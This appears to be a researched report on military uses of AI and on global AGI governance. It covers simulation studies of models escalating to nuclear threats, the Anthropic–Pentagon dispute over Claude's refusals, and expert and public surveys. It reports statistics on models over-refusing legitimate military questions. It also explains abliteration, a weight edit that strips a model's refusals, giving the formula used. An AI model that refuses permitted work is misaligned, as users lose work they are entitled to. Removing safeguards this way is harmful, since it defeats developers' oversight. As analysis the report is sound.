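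Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, the lowest share of any model. GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest share, at 23%. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. GLM chose nuclear options more often than any other model, whether advising the United States or China, while ERNIE chose them least often when advising China. If nationality affected the models' advice, it did not affect all the Chinese models in the same way, and the researchers do not attribute the differences to where the developers are based.

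Changing the state in the question had a larger effect than changing the model. Averaged over all the models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 15 between the most and least escalatory models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike increased the nuclear share by at most 8 points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models. Some of the variation between states may reflect their real policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

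The models almost never refused to answer, whichever state they were advising. Getting a current model to take a particular state's side therefore seems easy, at least in simulations, since it takes little more than naming the state in the prompt. This supports the sceptic's view that states could readily have AI with separate objectives, although the models show no lasting loyalty, because they switch sides when the prompt names a different state.

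The models' answers also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked the same question twice might be advised to threaten nuclear war the first time and to hold back the second.

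The design of the experiment can matter more than the model or the state. Both this test and Payne's games included GPT-5.2. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had used nuclear weapons in 2% of turns, it would have used them in about 28% of games of that length, but it used them in 64% of its games. A model answering a single question has no earlier losses to make up for and faces no opponent who keeps advancing, so a model that looks restrained in a questionnaire may not stay restrained in a long crisis.

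### Cooperation between agents

In a crisis, cooperation has already broken down, but simpler games allow it to develop. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a game close to the oil-field dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the outcomes rank as they do in that dilemma. The first attack ends the game, and the agents do not know how many rounds there will be. Chupilkin ran 320 games in four versions, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

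In the basic version, which had two agents, 65% of the games ended in war, nearly always in the first round. With three agents, 81% did. Some of this increase is expected because there was one more agent that might attack. But individual agents also attacked more often, 62% of them in the three-agent games compared with 49% in the two-agent games. This gives a little support to the fear that a world with many rival systems would be less stable than one with two.

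When the agents could send each other public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell to 42.5%. In some games, GPT-5 proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round ahead. The messages reduced attacks made out of mutual fear, and the number of games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7. But they did not protect agents that kept their word from those that broke it, and the number of games in which one side attacked a peaceful opponent went from 25 to 27.

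The choice of model mattered about as much as the rules. Across all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the 40 two-agent games without a known end. When Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, including Sonnet's. The usual reasoning is that agents have nothing to lose by attacking in the last round, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. A model's record of cooperation under one set of rules may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do under another.

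Messages are not binding, but programs that read each other's code before acting might solve that problem. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models write such programs for two-player games. The models produced code that examines the opponent's program and adapts to it, so they can already do the basics. But each side sees only the other's program, not the model that wrote it, which could later write a different one.

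Cooperation between AI agents can also harm other people. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, both in a game about sharing network resources and in one where rival firms decide how much to produce. Firms that cooperate by cutting production raise prices for their customers.

### From a game to a government

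The list of available actions can produce a result by itself. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, models could only cooperate with arms control or decline, and GLM declined in 72% of its answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions. Most real treaties are conditional, so the original question left out the most realistic answer and could make a model open to such treaties look hostile to them. The available actions don't explain every result, since Payne's models had eight ways to concede and used none of them.

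An escalation score gives the same value to a lawful strike on a tank and an unlawful strike on a hospital if both fall into the same category. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds separate measures of legal and moral risk to the eight-country approach.

Unlike a real president, a model playing one can't phone an ally, wait for better intelligence or take a night to reconsider unless the designers allow it. It was probably trained on a lot of fiction and Cold War strategy in which such leaders escalate, and it may be continuing that kind of story. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, and got similar average escalation scores when they called it a simulation instead. This suggests that the models weren't aggressive merely because they treated the scenario as a game, but they dated from 2023, and newer models may be better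 at recognising a test.

Results also become outdated quickly as companies release new models. GPT-4 escalated about half as much as GPT-3.5 in the calm world, although OpenAI released them only months apart. Claude 2.0 was among the most restrained models in that experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. The games were different, so this doesn't prove that Claude became more aggressive, but it is a reason not to treat restraint as a fixed property of a company's models.

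None of these systems had power over a state. When a model chose a full nuclear attack, no officer had to decide whether to carry out the order, and no government had to decide whether to submit. A single AGI governing the world would depend on those decisions, and these experiments can't measure them because language models also play the governments.

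## What armed forces use now

Armed forces use AI for so many jobs that the term "military AI" is not very informative. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) groups the systems by what they do. Some support decisions by processing intelligence or suggesting targets. Others are built into weapons and may guide a drone on its final approach to a target, run a whole engagement or coordinate a swarm. AI also helps with logistics, developing tactics and administrative paperwork. Much of this use is secret, so the paper infers some uses from what armed forces are known to need. It argues that an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another.

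The military systems in use now also have, at most, narrow objectives set by people. MetaConstellation, a product of the American contractor Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alerts its users when something matches a rule they have written. It can recognise a tank, but it has no objective concerning who wins. A drone that has locked on to a vehicle has a narrow objective, and its operator picked the vehicle.

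Language models are a better test of the claim. One model can do many of these jobs, and its developer has already trained values and habits into it. An army that wants different values or habits has to retrain the model, instruct it differently or find another supplier.

### Claude Gov

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the US government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, since March 2025.

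Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models refuse less often than the commercial Claude when they handle classified material and are better at languages that matter to intelligence agencies, so their training is different. Their safeguards are also weaker. The commercial service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

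By January 2026 the department's usage policy was also wider, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model.

The government mostly had custody of the department's Claude. The court record supports Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch, and Lin found that the government had backed away from arguing otherwise. Anthropic can change the department's Claude only by training a replacement.

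Agencies want a special version because the commercial one can refuse requests that are part of their work. In 2025, for example, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. The CDC wanted a model that recognised its work as legitimate, and nothing about the episode suggests it wanted one with different loyalties.

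### The demand for any lawful use

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. During talks about adding Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. But the company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its deeply held values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

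On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The designation would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though using the Act would imply that it was essential. At the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, his under secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

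This dispute was between an army and a supplier from the same country. The department wanted to decide for itself what a lawful mission required. The supplier had already agreed to help hack the country's enemies, and nobody claimed that Claude was neutral between the United States and China, so the government was not replacing an impartial AI with a patriotic one.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case. The law Lin considered concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but on 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

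On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. The majority held that the question under this law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

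The two courts also saw Claude's refusals differently. Lin found that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had heard only good reports of Claude's performance from its government customers. According to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion piece, the appeals court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The difference matters because an officer who can break a contract in an emergency still can't order a model to stop refusing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the law too broadly.

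The majority's reasoning would apply even more strongly to a peace-oriented AGI, because its makers would openly design it to refuse some military tasks. On this reading of the law, the Pentagon could exclude the system from its networks for those refusals alone, even though the makers would have good reasons for them.

The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, possibly by the full court. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive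 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but Anthropic's challenge was unresolved.

The exclusion of Claude was never complete. While defending the designation that Lin later struck down, the Justice Department said it would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

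Civilian agencies have gone further. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The hosting and vetting are special, but the task is defensive, and these teams are far from having an AI whose objective is for America to win.

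### What the other developers accepted

Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude, including all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

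GenAI.mil now offers several models tuned for government use. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was unimpressed because the platform would not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. He said he paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a separate military system may be a version of the civilian one with fewer connections to other tools.

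OpenAI's terms look surprisingly close to those the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that its contracts do not allow use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract passage that OpenAI published in February allows its AI to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, which currently requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. If a future secretary relaxed that policy, the part of the restriction that depends on it would weaken too. Anthropic's version depended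 on Anthropic's judgement, and Michael complained that officials would have had to call the company for an exception.

Other developers kept less control over how the government uses their AI. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to let its AI be used in classified systems for all lawful purposes. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Google's contract mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, but gives the company no right to veto the government's operational decisions. The Pentagon seems willing to accept a supplier with principles, provided the supplier doesn't make the final decision on how they apply.

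### How often models refuse, and how to stop them

A contract to use a model doesn't matter much if the model won't answer soldiers' questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), Jack FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers, tried to measure how often this happens. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, many involving violence, terrorism or military technology. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones, and counted outright refusals separately from evasive answers.

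The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions, and the highest rate of evasion was 21.3%. These are extremes rather than typical results, but they show that a developer's ordinary safety training can make a model almost useless for some military work, even when nobody meant to keep soldiers from using it.

The researchers then removed refusals from a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) OpenAI lets anyone download. The method, called abliteration, relies on the discovery that refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in a model's internal activity. Take h as the list of numbers that represents this activity at some point in the model. Researchers average h over requests that the model refuses and over requests that it answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives the refusal direction r. They then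 alter the model so that in effect it replaces h with

h − (h · r) r

where h · r measures how far the activity points towards refusal. What remains has no component in that direction, so the model largely loses the ability to refuse.

The edit raised the share of questions that the model answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2% in relative terms, so a score of 80 would fall to about 78. A government that holds a model's weights can therefore remove most of its refusals without asking its developer, and with little loss of performance on other military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues think the edit is only a stopgap and want developers to train models more deeply for military work. Their company would gain from that, though the measurements don't depend on that recommendation.

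Abliteration reduces a model's refusals without changing which side, if any, it favors. The edited model would explain how to ambush an American convoy as readily as a Russian one. This may be good enough for an army, because the army controls who can use the model.

The same result is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep military AI peaceful through training. Suppose an international body gave every army a copy of a model that refused to plan invasions. If the armies received the weights, each could do to its copy what EdgeRunner did to gpt-oss-20b. To prevent that, the body would have to keep the weights and run the model itself, but governments would then object that someone else could switch it off.

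### China

Much less is publicly known about China's use, since no Chinese supplier has taken the army to court. The clearest early case is a 2024 paper by Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute. It describes ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. The researchers built it from Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released for download, and adapted it using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters reported on the paper that November. The paper shows that people inside the Chinese military system retrained an American model, but not that any unit used the result.

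Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called this use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama too. ChatBIT is thus a fairly pure example of separate custody and retraining, since it began as a copy of a model that the other side could also use.

More recent evidence points to Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out support missions on its own. Reuters later found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders show what these bodies wanted to buy, but not whether the products arrived or worked, or whether commanders relied on them.

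Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because a supplier has at least won the work. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted nearly 2,900 AI-related Chinese military awards from 2023 and 2024, made to more than 1,500 organisations. With so many suppliers, China is unlikely to have a single military AI with a single purpose. But the count leaves out secret purchases, which may well include the most important systems.

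China offers one case of national values in training. Since 2023 its rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's own chatbot repeats the government's position that Taiwan is part of China. The dispute over Taiwan is the one most likely to start a war between the great powers. But repeating a position is different from working out how to impose it by force, and the rules don't cover any systems the army runs for itself.

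### France and Israel

France shows that a state may want its own AI system even when its allies have better ones. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the Paris company Mistral that gives the forces access to Mistral's models, run on French infrastructure. France is in NATO and has no plan to fight the United States, but the agreement gives it assurance that neither the US government nor an American company can turn the service off.

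The Israeli defence ministry did not have that assurance. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for one of the ministry's units, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. The Pentagon's fears centred on Anthropic, but Anthropic could not have done the same to a copy of Claude Gov.

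Israel also has its own targeting software. The magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and said its systems are tools to help analysts. If the officers' account is right, Lavender is closer than any chatbot to a machine working for one side, since its only task was to find that side's enemies. But it had learned to recognise patterns that people had labelled for it, and would have marked Israelis instead if they had supplied different labels.

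### Whose side the systems are on

The table sorts the main cases by how each differs from the ordinary civilian product and by who could interfere with it.

| System | What differs | Who could alter it or cut it off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, United States | Training, permissions, custody | The Pentagon; Anthropic only through the next version | Court findings |
| OpenAI's models, United States | Permissions | OpenAI, which runs its own safeguards | Company statements |
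| ChatBIT, China | Training, custody | Its Chinese developers | Research paper; use unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek in the Chinese army | Custody, possibly training | The army or its contractors | A vehicle on display; otherwise inferred from tenders |
| Mistral's models, France | Custody, hardware | The French ministry | Official announcement |
| Microsoft's cloud, Israel | Little | Microsoft | Company statement and press reports |

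Separate systems exist, and governments work hard to control how they use them and who can interfere. But there is no public evidence in any of these cases that a developer trained a general model to seek one country's advantage. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have needed such a model, since it replaced Claude with two other companies' products in a few months. That would have been hard if it had relied on a loyalty to the United States that Anthropic had built into Claude over years. When Michael compared ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, he talked about speed and what users liked.

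Which side a model serves seems to depend on its instructions and the task. An analyst at a Pacific base might ask a model to find the weak points in a Chinese radar network, and a historian might ask the same model about German radar in 1943 in nearly the same words. The model can do both jobs well without a lasting preference for either side. This is consistent with the crisis experiments, in which models played whichever state the prompt named.

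In one sense, this is enough to support the sceptic's claim. A system that plans one country's attacks serves that country's ends wherever its objective is stored, and the distinction makes no difference to the people under attack. But the sceptic's claim was partly about AGI, and for AGI it matters where the objective is stored. If a tool takes its objective from its instructions, a government that signs a peace treaty could redirect it immediately. A system trained to pursue its country's advantage might keep doing so after the treaty was signed.

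Armies could move from the first kind to the second. A model that runs a campaign for weeks, with the radio jammed and nobody to correct it, needs more durable objectives than a chatbot answering questions. The White House's demand in June for models that the government can steer from within suggests a move in that direction, as does EdgeRunner's call for deeper military training, but neither proves that anyone has built such a system. A classified programme to build one could also exist without appearing in court records or tenders.

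### One supplier, several armies

Armies buy AI from a short list of companies. Within the Western alliance, separate national systems are often the same product with different data and permissions. Palantir sells a version of Maven to NATO, and OpenAI's July statement lists partnerships in cyber defence with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Wood and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that claims to have collected 2 billion pictures from Russian social media, offered its services to Ukraine.

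Rivals share less, though ChatBIT shows that they can still share a good deal. Anyone can download Llama, DeepSeek or gpt-oss, and an army that builds on one of these models inherits its tendencies and weaknesses. Developers also train their models on much of the same text, so even models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

Similar systems might agree more easily on who would win a war, but only if rival armies gave them the same evidence. Similarity would not make the systems cooperate, since copies of a single model built up arms against one another in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues.

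Systems that use the same model also share its failures. Suppose a decoy fools an image-recognition model 5% of the time. Two models with unrelated weaknesses would both be fooled only 0.25% of the time, so a commander who checked one against the other would be fairly safe. Two copies of the same model would both be fooled 5% of the time, so the second check would add nothing. Michael's policy of using several suppliers helps only to the extent that their models make different mistakes.

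An enemy with the same weights can test thousands of decoys on its own copy until it finds one that works nearly every time. Armies therefore have a reason to move away from shared models even if they are content with how those models behave. They would retrain them in secret, and a rival who assumed that the two systems still reasoned alike would have no way of noticing when they stopped doing so.

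## What experts and the public say about a single AI authority

Opinions can show whether people would accept a single AI authority and what they expect other governments to do, but not whether one is feasible, which depends on technology and power. Expectations about other governments matter because a government that thinks treaties will fail has a reason to keep building its own AI.

### Experts on treaties

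The 55 contributors to the first phase of The Millennium Project's study came from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. According to a presentation by The Millennium Project (2023), staff interviewed about 25 of them and "documented" the other 30. Sam Altman's views, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. ChatGPT's answers appear alongside those of the human experts.

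Goertzel, who now runs the AI company SingularityNET, expected governments to sign treaties against an AGI arms race "and just not obey them", because AGI would make their countries richer and stronger. He still thought an agreement not to use AI to kill or spy on people was worthwhile, even if governments often broke it. He said that really controlling AGI would take enforcement in the style of Orwell's *1984*, because developers would need fewer and fewer computers to build it. He preferred to fund AGI on decentralised networks that no government or company controls, which is also his company's business. The AI Nanny he proposed in 2011 would also have watched the whole world, but the AI itself would have been in charge, and he trusts governments much less.

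An anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Sciences was blunter: "No true serious global cooperation is possible." This academic expected the United States and China to do anything to lead in AI, and other countries to form coalitions only against one another. The academic argued that humans naturally compete for resources at every level of society, but that argument would also rule out the 1987 missile treaty, which lasted for years. The academic argued more convincingly that the leading country could design global rules that quietly protect its lead, as the Soviet Union suspected the United States of doing with the Baruch Plan.

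Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought there was a chance of global coordination. He argued that authoritarian and democratic governments both fear losing control, and that the nuclear powers signed treaties during the Cold War because each had more to lose by staying out. He expected China to negotiate because it had moved fastest on regulation. But even if he is right about cooperation, the result would not be a single AI authority. The Cold War treaties left each side with its own weapons, and Bengio proposed several secure, decentralised laboratories under multinational oversight.

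A retired OECD specialist, also anonymous, agreed with Goertzel that enforcement would have to be harsh. The specialist said an effective treaty would have to permit invading a country and replacing its leaders if nothing milder could stop it from building an uncontrollable superintelligence. The specialist accepted this because a single failure could kill everyone, and called even a global surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable to extinction". To make such a dictatorship less likely, the treaty would cover only the risk of extinction and leave states sovereign in everything else. Goertzel and the specialist disagree more about how dangerous AGI would be without enforcement than about what enforcement requires. Goertzel thinks most developers mean well and that their good intentions are the biggest source of safety.

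### Enough good AGIs

Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction author, thought that nobody could prevent an AGI arms race but that it could still turn out well. In his view, a good outcome requires only enough good AGIs to coordinate, identify the bad ones and build networks of trust among themselves.

He also suggested that, to make more of them good, participating countries require all AI hardware to contain a chip with unalterable code. This code would add shared goals to those the AI's owner had given it. The chip could make the AGI describe its thoughts in ordinary language, perhaps once a second, and check whether its plans would reduce suffering, increase prosperity and take account of their consequences.

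The number of good AGIs needed to restrain bad ones depends on how powerful they are. A thousand well-behaved systems on laptops could not restrain one that ran a great power's data centres and drone factories. Systems loyal to different states would also struggle to agree on who the bad actors were. In a crisis over Taiwan, an American system and a Chinese one might each sincerely conclude that the other was the aggressor. A shared chip might help, but a government that wants to prevent anyone else from altering its military AI would have a strong reason to leave the chip out.

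### The Delphi survey

The second phase, a Real-Time Delphi survey, had far more participants. In this kind of survey, people give their judgements, see what others said and can revise their answers as often as they like until the deadline. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results of the survey, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. They rated five ways of governing AGI by how effective each would be.

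| Proposed arrangement | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 30% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some functions left to other international agencies | 47% | 29% | 25% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
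| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

Central and decentralised arrangements did about equally well. The UN agency was rated highly by 85 people and the AGI that nobody owns by 84, though some people may have rated both highly. The plan to gather the chips in a few places, which would concentrate power most, got the most low ratings.

None of these arrangements would put an AGI in charge of states. In the most popular one, narrow AI systems would carry out particular tasks and report to people. The participants also rated 41 possible rules and features. The highest-rated was a rule that an AGI must not disable its human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention, which three quarters of participants gave 9 or 10 out of 10. The AI Nanny would break this rule because almost nobody could change it.

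Some ratings may not measure effectiveness. Several people commented that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, which is a forecast rather than a reason to think it would work. One participant gave a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence mostly to make people more likely to discuss it. Participants could also see one another's comments, so they may have given similar answers because of good arguments or because they wanted to fit in.

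The sample was not random either. For its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), the Millennium Project invited everyone who studied or worked on the subject. The participants included AI researchers, futurists, consultants, civil servants and two science fiction authors. About 39% were from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. People who think global governance is hopeless were probably less likely to take part. Many of the questions were also only about what a UN agency should do, not whether there should be one. Despite this bias in their favour, the three plans for a UN agency or international chip centres each got high ratings from less than half the panel.

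The comments show why. Some participants thought the UN was the only possible home for AGI governance, while one called it untrustworthy. Others asked why the UN would succeed with AGI after failing to stop nuclear proliferation or the use of land mines. One wanted an agency that relied on persuasion, because it could not enforce rules on sovereign countries. Another wanted majority rule with no vetoes.

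The licensing questions covered only nonmilitary AGI, so they left out the military systems that most concern the sceptic. Participants noticed the omission, and one asked how a civilian agency would control the spread of AGI among armed forces. Another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective. A third worried that decentralisation would produce many trustworthy AGIs that were individually powerless, alongside numerous corporate or government ones with "colossal powers to act".

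In the study's third phase, the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes five scenarios to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The scenarios were still in peer review. Goertzel wrote one and the project's head, Jerome Glenn, wrote another. Scenarios can reveal gaps in a plan, but five authors' stories are weak evidence of which future is likely. Glenn also chaired an expert panel on AGI, with Bengio among its members, for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. He is not a neutral pollster, since he argues in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the UN, that any agreement on AGI will need a global system to enforce it.

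### Would the public hand over the armies?

One recent American poll came close to asking about a peacekeeping AGI. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November (*Toplines*, 2025). The firm told them that military conflicts continued to rage around the world, including in Ukraine. It then asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support giving an advanced system "the authority to control all of the world's largest militaries" to reduce deaths from war. Of those surveyed, 35% supported the idea and 56% opposed it, including 40% who strongly opposed it.

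Support for giving AI government power was 40% among those aged 18 to 24 and 30% among those aged 35 to 39, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 49% of conservatives and 24% of liberals favoured the idea. This is surprising because American conservatives are usually more suspicious of world government, though perhaps many of them did not think of the idea that way.

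The poll's wording may have encouraged this support, because it gave a good reason to say yes and mentioned no drawbacks. The question did not spell out that the president would lose command of the American military, which is among the world's largest, or say who would build the AI or whether anyone could switch it off. Including those details would probably reduce support. The Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, used the results to warn that young people were too willing to hand power to AI.

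The same voters were more open to AI in domestic politics. After being told that many Americans were unhappy with their government, 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an AI control most public policy, while 49% opposed it.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* uses a better sample of 5,023 American adults of all ages, recruited through random sampling of home addresses. In that June 2025 survey, 60% opposed AI having any role in decisions about how to govern the country, as Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports. By comparison, 74% accepted a role for it in weather forecasting.

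Opposition to any role for AI in government was 11 percentage points higher in Pew's survey than opposition to giving AI control was in Rasmussen's, even though anyone who rejects any role should also reject control. The difference in age probably explains some of the gap, and the complaint about politicians in Rasmussen's question may also contribute. Neither firm tried both wordings on the same people, so the two effects can't be separated.

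### Better than politicians

Surveys outside the United States also find a large minority open to AI making political decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of people in a European survey would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. More recently, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. That sample averages only 16 people per country, too few to show what people in any one country think.

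People who agree with that statement may be complaining about politicians more than asking for a new ruler. The same organisation found that participants strongly preferred AI that helped them make their own informed choices. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but people can trust a chatbot to explain a tax law without wanting it to decide tax policy.

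They also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies and only 15.5% distrusted chatbots. Somebody would have to build and maintain a peacekeeping AGI, so a question that doesn't mention the builder will probably overstate how many people would accept the system.

Trust in governments to handle AI varies even more. In another survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89% of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. In many countries, trust depended on whether people supported the governing parties. A Greek government might therefore find it easier than an Indian one to persuade voters to accept a common AI authority, though people who distrust their own government may not trust a foreign AI system either.

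### Support for military AI

Hinton, who also contributed to the 2023 study, thought public outcry might persuade an American administration to accept something like a Geneva Convention for autonomous soldiers. "But then you have to deal with Putin," he added. The recent polls on this subject are American, so they bear on his point about public pressure in the United States but not on whether Russia would agree.

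Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. A Morning Consult poll on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, offered the middle option of researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. ITIF reported that 49% supported this option and another 21% favoured deployment, so 70% supported at least research. Someone who supported research but not deployment could reasonably tell Gallup that they opposed development and still be counted in ITIF's 70%.

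In an ITIF (2026) poll of 1,976 adults, taken during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. The Pentagon pressed on regardless, which shows that a government can build military AI on terms most voters dislike.

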